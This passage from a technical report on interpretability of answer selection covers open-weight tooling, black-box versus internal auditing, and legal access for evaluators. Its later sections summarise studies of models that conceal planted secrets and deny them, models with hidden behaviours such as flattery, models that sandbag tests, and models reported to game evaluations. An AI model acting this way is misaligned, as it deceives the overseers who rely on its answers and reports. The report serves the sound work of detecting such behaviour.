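Wang and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model spreads its knowledge over more components. The result for heads is striking because OLMoE has only 256 of them, compared with 1,024 in OLMo, so a larger share was disabled, yet the harm was smaller. The neuron result is less clear because some of the disabled neurons in OLMoE belong to experts that the router wouldn't have used for a given prompt, and disabling those has no effect on that prompt.

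The comparison can't establish that routing is the cause, because OLMoE was trained on twice as much text, with more code and mathematics, and has half as many layers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in data may be a confound.

Their measures would also need changes to work on multiple-choice questions. If A, B, C and D are all among the ten most likely tokens, the test would count a wrong label as a success. The neuron score would have to use the right label's lead over the others, as $c_i$ does.

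### What should carry over from ordinary models

Most of what researchers know about how models choose answer labels concerns attention heads, which mixture-of-experts models usually don't route. These models could therefore contain the same kinds of heads as Chinchilla, with some gathering information about the right option and others fetching its label. The method of Tulchinskii and colleagues, which reads an answer from one head's queries and keys, can also be applied unchanged. Xu and colleagues didn't study attention heads, so it is still a prediction that mixture-of-experts models choose labels in the same way.

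The feed-forward results may also apply to experts. If experts raise the scores of all the labels by similar amounts, as Wiegreffe and colleagues found for Olmo's feed-forward layers, most of them should have a $c_i$ close to zero at the final colon, even when their outputs are large. The small effects of swapping experts in Qwen3.6 are compatible with this, but a swap only measures the difference between an expert and its replacement, not what either contributes on its own.

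In a mixture-of-experts model, a value vector that always favors A, like those in GPT-2 and Llama 2, would have an effect only when the router chose its expert. The model might then prefer A in one subject and not in another, if the router used different experts for them. To test this, an analyst could put the right answer in each position in turn and compare the preference for A between questions where the expert was active and questions where it wasn't. Making the router include the expert and then exclude it on the same questions would show whether the expert causes the difference.

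When patching an attention head, researchers also have to decide whether to hold routing fixed or let it change, because the head's output reaches the routers in its own layer and later ones. A head that seems to fetch the label might instead affect the answer by changing which experts run. This is unlikely if patching the head has about the same effect whether or not routing is fixed.

A few designs also route attention. In *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022), a router selects several heads for each token and weights their outputs, much as other models do with feed-forward experts. A head that retrieves the label on one question might be inactive on the next, so the analyst would have to record which heads the router selected at the final colon before comparing their contributions.

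## What open weights make possible

For most of the internal experiments on Olmo, Llama and Qwen, researchers first downloaded the model's files, which contain its learned weights, its tokenizer and a description of its architecture. Anyone with these files and suitable hardware can run the model, record or change its internal states, compute gradients and train it further.

Gradients speed up the search for important components. Patching all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time takes 1,024 runs per question. A gradient gives a rough estimate of every head's effect from one run of each prompt and one backward pass:

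$$\Delta D \approx \left(f_h^{\text{clean}} - f_h^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial f_h}$$

Here $f_h$ is the output of head $h$ at the final colon, and $D$ is B's lead over A in the corrupted run. The estimate assumes that the lead changes linearly, which is rarely true, so the analyst should still patch the highest-ranked heads.

Most open-weight releases omit the training data. Without it, an outsider can't check whether the model saw the MMLU questions in training, which could explain why it picks the right option when shown only the options. Releases also tend to omit the versions saved during training, which would show when label binding appeared. They usually leave out the system around the model too. A chat service may add hidden instructions, filters or tools, so its answer to the corn question can differ from the answer the same weights give on a researcher's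 machine.

The Olmo models are an exception, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data, code and intermediate versions. A researcher could use the data to examine why Olmo starts to prepare the letter A when the labels are Q, Z, R and X. The cause may be that such lists are rare in ordinary text. Counting them in the data would show whether they are rare, but proving that this is the cause would require training a second model on text with more of them.

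### Memory for a trillion parameters

The largest open-weight models have about one trillion parameters. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits and one byte at 8 bits, so the weights alone need this much memory:

| Bits per parameter | Memory | GPUs with 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 |

Running the model also takes memory for its internal states and for the keys and values of earlier tokens. Full retraining takes far more memory. A common method stores gradients, a second copy of the weights and two running averages, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB for a model with a trillion parameters. Researchers with less hardware usually train a small set of added weights instead.

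Mixture-of-experts models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. This mainly saves computation, because any token may be routed to any expert and all of them have to be available. If the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B picked 8 of its 128 experts at random for each token, a 30-token prompt would use $1 - (15/16)^{30}$, or about 86 per cent, of the experts in each layer. Real routers don't choose at random, but even a short prompt can involve many experts. An analyst can keep idle experts in ordinary memory or on disk, though moving them to the GPU makes each run much slower.

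Researchers have nevertheless studied models of this size. *vLLM-Lens*, a post introducing a tool of the same name, reports tests of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 on four machines with four H100 GPUs each. At 80 GB each, the 16 GPUs have 1,280 GB of memory in total, so the weights must have used fewer than 16 bits each.

Storing internal states can be another obstacle. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes saving the residual stream at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken almost a year. Ten groups of eight GPUs, with each group processing 14,000 tokens per second, can do it in about six hours.

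Goodfire needed this much data to train a sparse autoencoder, but patching experiments on multiple-choice questions need much less. At Goodfire's 11 kilobytes per state, storing the states at the final colon after each of 60 layers would take about 660 megabytes for 1,000 questions.

### Fast attention and rounded weights

Simple attention code builds a table for each head, with a weight for every pair of positions. For a 4,000-token prompt, each table has 16 million entries. Saving all the tables from a model with 1,024 heads would take about 33 GB at 16 bits per entry.

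Fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, never stores the full table. It processes the keys and values in blocks and keeps only running totals. Let $m$ be the highest match score so far, $m'$ the highest after the current block, and $s_j$ the scores in that block. The code updates a total weight $L$ and a weighted sum of values $o$:

$$L \leftarrow e^{m-m'} L + \sum_j e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad o \leftarrow e^{m-m'} o + \sum_j e^{s_j - m'} v_j$$

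After the last block, $o/L$ is the same mixture of values that ordinary attention produces, apart from rounding. The code has discarded the individual weights by then, so an analyst can't see which label the head attended to.

The usual solution is to switch to slower "eager" code, which does build the table. TransformerLens' *supported_architectures package*, part of a widely used analysis library's documentation, describes forcing this setting for a model family called Apertus. For answer selection, it takes less memory to save the query at the final colon and all the keys, then compute only the last row of each table. For the 4,000-token prompt, these rows take about 8 megabytes across all heads.

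Fast software lacks more than attention weights. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) explains that companies run models on specialized inference engines and can greatly reduce costs by disabling functions available during development.

Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, changes the model. At 4 bits, each weight in a group can take only one of 16 values. If these values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 is rounded to 0.3, and the model combines many such errors in every layer. Abbas and colleagues' tests of compressed models showed how much this can affect label scores in small models.

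In a mixture-of-experts model, a small error can also send a token to a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that this can greatly amplify errors. In tests of Mixtral with 16-bit numbers, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that size in one logit changes the relative probability of two labels by only 0.2 per cent. The coarser rounding of a 4-bit copy can cause larger errors, so an analyst who finds a label-fetching head in such a copy should repeat the patch at 16 bits.

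Sometimes the 4-bit version is an official release. The popular inference engine vLLM supports Inkling, a trillion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, at both 4 and 16 bits. The vLLM project gives speeds on four GB200 GPUs, whose combined memory of less than 800 GB can hold only the 4-bit version. If most users run that version, its mechanism produces their answers.

### Tools in late 2026

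The Hugging Face library *transformers* can load most open-weight models, and analysts can attach their own code to any component of a model. According to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the library added support for the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in October. The library is slow, running at roughly a tenth of the speed of vLLM according to the *vLLM-Lens* post.

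TransformerLens lets researchers read and edit the internals of different models at a common set of points. Earlier versions rebuilt each model in the library's own code, which delayed support for new ones. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced that the library now wraps the original Hugging Face code and supports 9,000 models. At its release in April, the new system could not split a model across several devices, which made it impractical for the largest models.

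The new version also stops centering the output matrix by default. Centering subtracts the vocabulary average from each token's logit. A head's contribution to B's logit can therefore differ between the old and new versions, while its contribution to B's lead over A stays the same.

The plug-in *vLLM-lens*, by Alan Cooney, works inside a fast inference engine. In one test, saving states from a single layer slowed the engine by only about 20 per cent. The plug-in reads and changes the residual stream, which is enough for probes and vocabulary projection, but finding a label-fetching head would require extra code.

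Another tool, interp-engine, offers 34 reading points, including some inside attention. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports that comparing the tool's outputs with those of other software on more than 50 models uncovered several wrong outputs in other engines. A surprising result is therefore worth repeating with a second tool.

Researchers without enough GPUs can send an experiment to a shared server. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a library, NNsight, that records the planned readings and changes as a graph, and a service, NDIF, that runs the graph on a model shared by many users. NDIF is free with a registered key. The pilot of a European counterpart, *eDIF* (2025), had slow downloads of internal states and occasional interruptions. Many patching experiments can avoid large downloads, because the server only has to return the change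 in B's lead.

Neuronpedia hosts sparse autoencoders for many open-weight models, including the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, so researchers studying these models do not need to train their own feature dictionaries. It does not list Goodfire's autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) draws graphs of how features affect one another and the logits. It holds attention weights fixed, so the graphs can't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. In April 2026, Neuronpedia added a version from the research group OpenMOSS that also traces attention.

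These are the largest models that the tools' own pages name or feature:

| Tool or resource | What it provides | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| *vLLM-Lens* | Residual stream | Kimi-K2.5, 1 trillion parameters |
| interp-engine | 34 reading and editing points | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| NDIF | Remote experiments | Llama 3.1, 405 billion |
| Neuronpedia | Sparse autoencoders | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
| *circuit-tracer* | Graphs of features | Gemma 3, 27 billion |

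The most detailed analyses are available only for models much smaller than those the simplest analyses can handle. An analyst can probe the residual stream of a trillion-parameter model with public tools, but would have to train a feature dictionary before splitting the model's attention scores into features.

### From an open model to a closed one

Models that give similar answers may use different mechanisms. If yellow is the right option and is on line B, a model could reach B either by marking yellow or by pointing to its line. Even if an open model and a closed one chose the same wrong labels, they could have done so for different reasons.

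Some steps of answer selection recur across model families. Olmo, Llama and Qwen all promote the right label in late layers, though the exact layers differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku and small Llama and Qwen models all have signals that mark an option as right. One can reasonably expect a closed model to contain heads that fetch labels, but not predict which layers they are in or the exact form of the signal that directs them.

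A model's size can also affect which mechanisms and behaviors researchers can find in it. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model could barely use labels, so studying it would not have revealed how the 70-billion-parameter version retrieves them. Venkatesh claims that fact recall in Qwen2.5 changes abruptly above a certain size and then depends on a single bottleneck, though the bottleneck may not be specific to facts. The *vLLM-Lens* post cites work by Read and colleagues, who found that GLM-5 gamed evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated. They did not find the same behavior in smaller models, so researchers had none to trace there.

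The strongest closed models are still more capable than the best open-weight ones. Their developers often keep the size and architecture secret, so outsiders cannot choose an open model that matches them in both. Trillion-parameter open models are closer in scale, but they may still differ in attention design and training.

A mechanism found in an open model can at least suggest a test for a closed one. If a model first represents the right option's position and only later converts it to a label, unusual labels may cause errors even when the model has identified the right option. Someone with access only to the model's text can check this. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the closed model shares the mechanism, and that the predicted errors would occur with a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. Seeing the errors would raise the chance of a shared mechanism to only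 60 per cent, because other mechanisms can also cause them, while not seeing them would lower it to 20 per cent.

### Replicating in-house studies

DeepMind ran the Chinchilla studies, and Anthropic ran most of the studies of Claude's internals. Neither company has released those models' weights, so outsiders can test only whether similar claims hold for other models.

Companies can still share their methods. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. They replaced the feed-forward layers with more readable features and traced how those features interact. For the small model, their largest replacement matched the original's most likely next token on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded cases where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, they added corrections that made the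 outputs match exactly. Because matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms, they also changed features and compared the effects with the original model's behavior.

The paper includes guidance for building the replacement model and code for viewing the graphs. Anthropic later released tools for open models and used them to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The *circuit-tracer* tutorial reproduces some findings from the companion paper on Claude. These replications show that the methods can find similar mechanisms in other models, but they can't confirm specific claims about Haiku.

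Newer methods have reached open models faster. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, report that the Jacobian lens was available for 12 open-weight models within days of its launch, with ready-made lenses for 36 models to download. They also offered a small Qwen model with a natural language autoencoder, which translates internal states into text. The autoencoder worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but they couldn't reproduce more complex results such as planning in poetry. The 1.5-billion-parameter model may not plan its poems, or its autoencoder may be too weak to detect a plan, so the failure is weak evidence about larger models.

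The correct-answer feature in Haiku raises the same problem. An outsider could use public feature dictionaries to look for it in Gemma 3 27B, testing hundreds of questions instead of the one that Kamath and colleagues studied. Finding it would show that the mechanism is not unique to Haiku, but failing to find it would not refute the original claim, because the models or the dictionaries might differ.

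Model owners could make some claims easier to check by publishing the data behind them, without releasing weights. Lieberum and colleagues analyzed one query and four keys per head from each of 1,024 prompts. At 128 numbers per vector, each head's data contains 655,360 numbers and would take up about 1.3 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Outsiders could use these numbers to recompute the three directions and the four clusters of labels. They would still have to trust that the numbers came from Chinchilla, and they couldn't repeat the experiments in which the researchers changed the model's attention.

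## What black-box evaluation cannot establish

Findings from an open model may not transfer to a closed one, so most people who evaluate closed models have to rely on the models' answers. The main objection is that different internal computations can give the same answers to every question in a test.

### Two models with the same score

Two models could both always recognize the right option but choose the letter they output in different ways. The first, the copying model, finds the line with the right option and outputs the label printed there. The second, the counting model, finds the same line, counts its position from the top and outputs the letter at that position in the alphabet, without using the printed label.

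An evaluator gives both models 1,000 questions with the labels A to D and puts the options of each question in all 24 possible orders. The models agree on all 24,000 prompts. They disagree only when the labels change:

| Labels from top to bottom | Line with yellow | Copying model | Counting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Second | B | B |
| A, B, C, D | Third | C | C |
| D, C, B, A | Second | C | B |
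| Q, Z, R, X | Second | Z | B |

More questions of the same kind would not have helped. If two models agree on 1,000 randomly drawn questions, the evaluator can be about 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3 per cent of such questions. But this figure doesn't apply to backward lists if the sample contained none. Casper and colleagues note more generally that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Here, the evaluator would have to assume that the models treat unfamiliar labels like familiar ones.

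### What a well-chosen prompt can rule out

A single prompt with the labels Q, Z, R and X can rule out the counting model. If a real model reliably outputs Z when yellow is on the second line, it must be using the printed label in some way.

Editing a prompt can also reveal the cause of errors that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for unexpected behavior and then edits the prompt to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`, it made the error in 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so an inability to do it can't explain the error. The names `upper` and `lower` also caused the error, while `multiplier`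 and `offset` did not. These experiments show that the names matter, but not which layers or attention heads are involved.

Some differences between models can't be found with any prompt. Suppose a third model counts lines when the labels are A to D in order and copies the printed label otherwise. It would always give the same answer as the copying model. To tell them apart, an analyst could take a prompt with yellow on line B and replace the internal state at the label B with the state from a label Q. The copying model would then answer Q, and the third model would still answer B.

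Two models can give the same answers by different internal routes, though further training could change one route without affecting the other. Untested inputs are a bigger problem for most evaluators. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

### The dispute over auditors' access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, partly because there are too many possible inputs to test. Auditors choose the ones they consider relevant, and their conclusions depend on that choice. With gradients, they can calculate which changes to an input would bring the model closer to a failure. If they can also train the model further, they can look for harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. With only black-box access, auditors also can't test a model separately from the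 filters around it, so they may not know which of the two caused a refusal.

Casper and colleagues also argue that internal states can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal states whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against such behavior than a set of neutral answers. However, like any probe, the classifier could miss information that is present, and the model might not use information that the classifier finds.

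*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model. Access to its training data, its training procedure or its architecture without the weights is not enough to establish how the model behaves, because models that share any one of these can still behave differently. Queries test the actual system, and auditors can use the same queries on models with different architectures and repeat them after an update, without seeing the company's trade secrets. The paper compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car, whereas access to the weights also lets the auditor inspect every part.

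The two papers disagree mainly about whether the extra evidence from greater access is worth the cost and the risk of leaks. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots, such as the developer's intentions, and that some audits need log-probabilities or more. An auditor with the weights can also run every black-box test. To limit the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues propose running auditors' experiments on the developer's servers, inviting auditors to work on site and using confidentiality agreements.

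The results of a black-box audit can be guaranteed to match a system's behavior only for the inputs and the version that the auditor tested. Cen and Alur overstate this when they write that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. For example, the counting model would pass any audit that used only ordinary labels.

### Finding knowledge that a model conceals

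Researchers can compare the methods by planting something in a model and checking how often investigators find it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use one of three secrets: a word to give hints about, an encoded instruction to follow, or the user's gender. When asked, the models denied knowing the secret. A smaller model then tried to guess it from a response, with or without the output of an additional tool.

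The best methods were black-box. One started the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret is:", much as evaluators start a reply to get an answer label. Another had the model write the user's next message. Such methods revealed the instruction or the gender more than 90 per cent of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoder features also helped, but less. When the investigator asked directly about the secret word, all methods were largely ineffective. (Cywiński and colleagues count these methods as black-box because they use only text, but an ordinary chat window doesn't let a user write the start of the model's reply.)

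The internal methods did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, but has to use the secret to give hints. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model gave hints about the word "smile" without writing it, and the logit lens showed a clear peak for that word around layers 30 to 37. The evidence found inside a model therefore depends on the prompt, as its answers do.

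How well internal methods appear to work can also depend on how researchers trained the secret into the model. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues did not mix unrelated conversations into the training data for two of the secrets. This biased the models' internal states towards those secrets and made the internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

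Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger comparison with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It could name ten possible behaviors at the end of each run:

| Additional tool | Runs that found the behavior |
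|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Changing internal states to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three black-box tools did no better than chat alone. The investigator often failed to use them, and it never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The gain therefore came largely from the helper's many varied prompts. No helper wrote new prompts for the internal tools, so the comparison partly measures how much prompting each investigator got.

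Whether the internal tools helped also depended on how the models had been trained. They helped most on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

In one case, the model was skeptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoder features, and 15 with the helper-written reply openings.

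More information made some investigations worse by misleading the investigator. Models whose internal states had been changed to make them more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued these instead of the real behavior. Pooling several investigations may reduce such mistakes. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found a model's hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs. It often stuck to early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

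### How much an internal tool can add

An ideal investigator would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever was unhelpful. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, also derive an upper limit on how much an internal tool can help. Let $D$ be the answers already observed, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's yes-or-no answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting $Y$, then:

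$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures, in nats, how much the tool reveals about the answer beyond what the investigator already knows. If it is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If it is zero, the tool can't raise accuracy, however detailed its output looks.

To measure the actual gains, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each prompt contained ten facts, such as a car's color and horsepower, and a rule used between one and four of them. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and others to give none. The investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. These are its average accuracies:

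| Additional information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients (best method) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

A truthful explanation was the best source, and it requires no internal access. When the explanation was missing or false, gradients worked best. The other internal methods provided no reliable benefit, since their differences from the first row are within the margin of error, about two points for each figure.

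Gradients measure how much each fact affects the decision, while the other methods mostly reflect which facts are in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues checked this by comparing the scores each method gave the facts. After they accounted for each fact's identity and value, the fact's role in the rule explained a further 56 per cent of the variation in scores for the best gradient method, but only about 2 per cent for the logit lens.

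Gradients gave an advantage of about ten points when the investigator saw only three decisions and had no truthful explanation. The advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. An auditor who can run many more queries may therefore need internal access less, at least when the behavior is as simple as these rules.

### Reading, changing and retraining

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on the unexpected behaviors their system had found. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior. Sparse autoencoder features did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and neither did two methods that describe internal states in words.

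The outputs of these tools almost always mentioned both the edited concept and the behavior, but rarely said that one caused the other. For one of the two methods that use words, the outputs explicitly said so for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change internal states, because the investigator could have used them to approximate the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against interventions such as those that restored Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answers in harmful contexts.

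Auditors who can train a model have further options. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and another team tried to identify them. The second team judged only one of the five correctly using the models' answers, new prompts and probes, and two when it could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of every underperforming model, but it also improved some of the ordinary ones. A higher score after training therefore did not prove that a model had been holding back.

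Two other training methods are promising. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński added a small set of weights that makes a model describe its own hidden behavior. Their method detected all seven behaviors they had planted, while an earlier method missed some and reported wrong ones instead. But the new method requires the data used to train the behavior into the model, which an outside auditor may not have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of training can reveal behaviors even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers them, but this method hasn't yet been compared with other auditing methods.

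Token probabilities can also be more useful than internal states. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), auditors compared a model with its original version to find the task on which someone had tampered with the model's training. Comparing next-token probabilities identified the task more often than either of two comparisons of internal states. Two other internal comparisons placed the task among the top three candidates for all 108 models, but they required clean models trained on the same task, which auditors will often not have.

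### Where internal explanations fall short

An explanation based on a model's internals can be convincing and still contain false details. This is true of the written descriptions from natural language autoencoders, one of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced these autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and reported that agents with this tool were better than agents without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model.

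*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such descriptions help a reader recognize the true account of a state. When the alternatives were accounts of other states, the reader chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four false claims, the reader chose correctly in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for guessing. Training rewards descriptions that make it possible to rebuild the state, which a description can do even if some of its claims are false. For the corn question, a description might correctly mention colors and a list of options but wrongly state that the model favors grey.

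*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims and let the tool use several layers and positions at once. It also found that training improves results on every auditing task at first, but that longer training can make the descriptions less useful for some of them.

Sparse autoencoders have a different weakness. Their features leave part of a model's activations unexplained, which also obscured the origin of Haiku's correct-answer feature. If an auditor finds no feature for a hidden behavior, the behavior may be absent, or it may be in the unexplained part.

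Internal experiments also cover only the prompts that researchers choose. The invented model counts lines when the labels are A to D and copies the label otherwise. An analyst who patched its states only on prompts with labels A to D would correctly find the counting mechanism but see no evidence of the copying one. Researchers with access to the weights therefore still need to try unusual labels.

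### What outside evaluators can access

Few outsiders can use these internal methods on a closed model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts. The Commission may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't explicitly mention internal states, but its wording could include them. It gives other evaluators no right of access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't guarantee those assessors access to weights or internal states.

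Other laws protect companies' information during audits. Cen and Alur point out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires confidentiality, and that California's privacy law doesn't force businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. Outside evaluators of unreleased models have therefore depended largely on the access companies agree to provide. In late 2025, that access was generally only black-box, according to Cywiński and colleagues.
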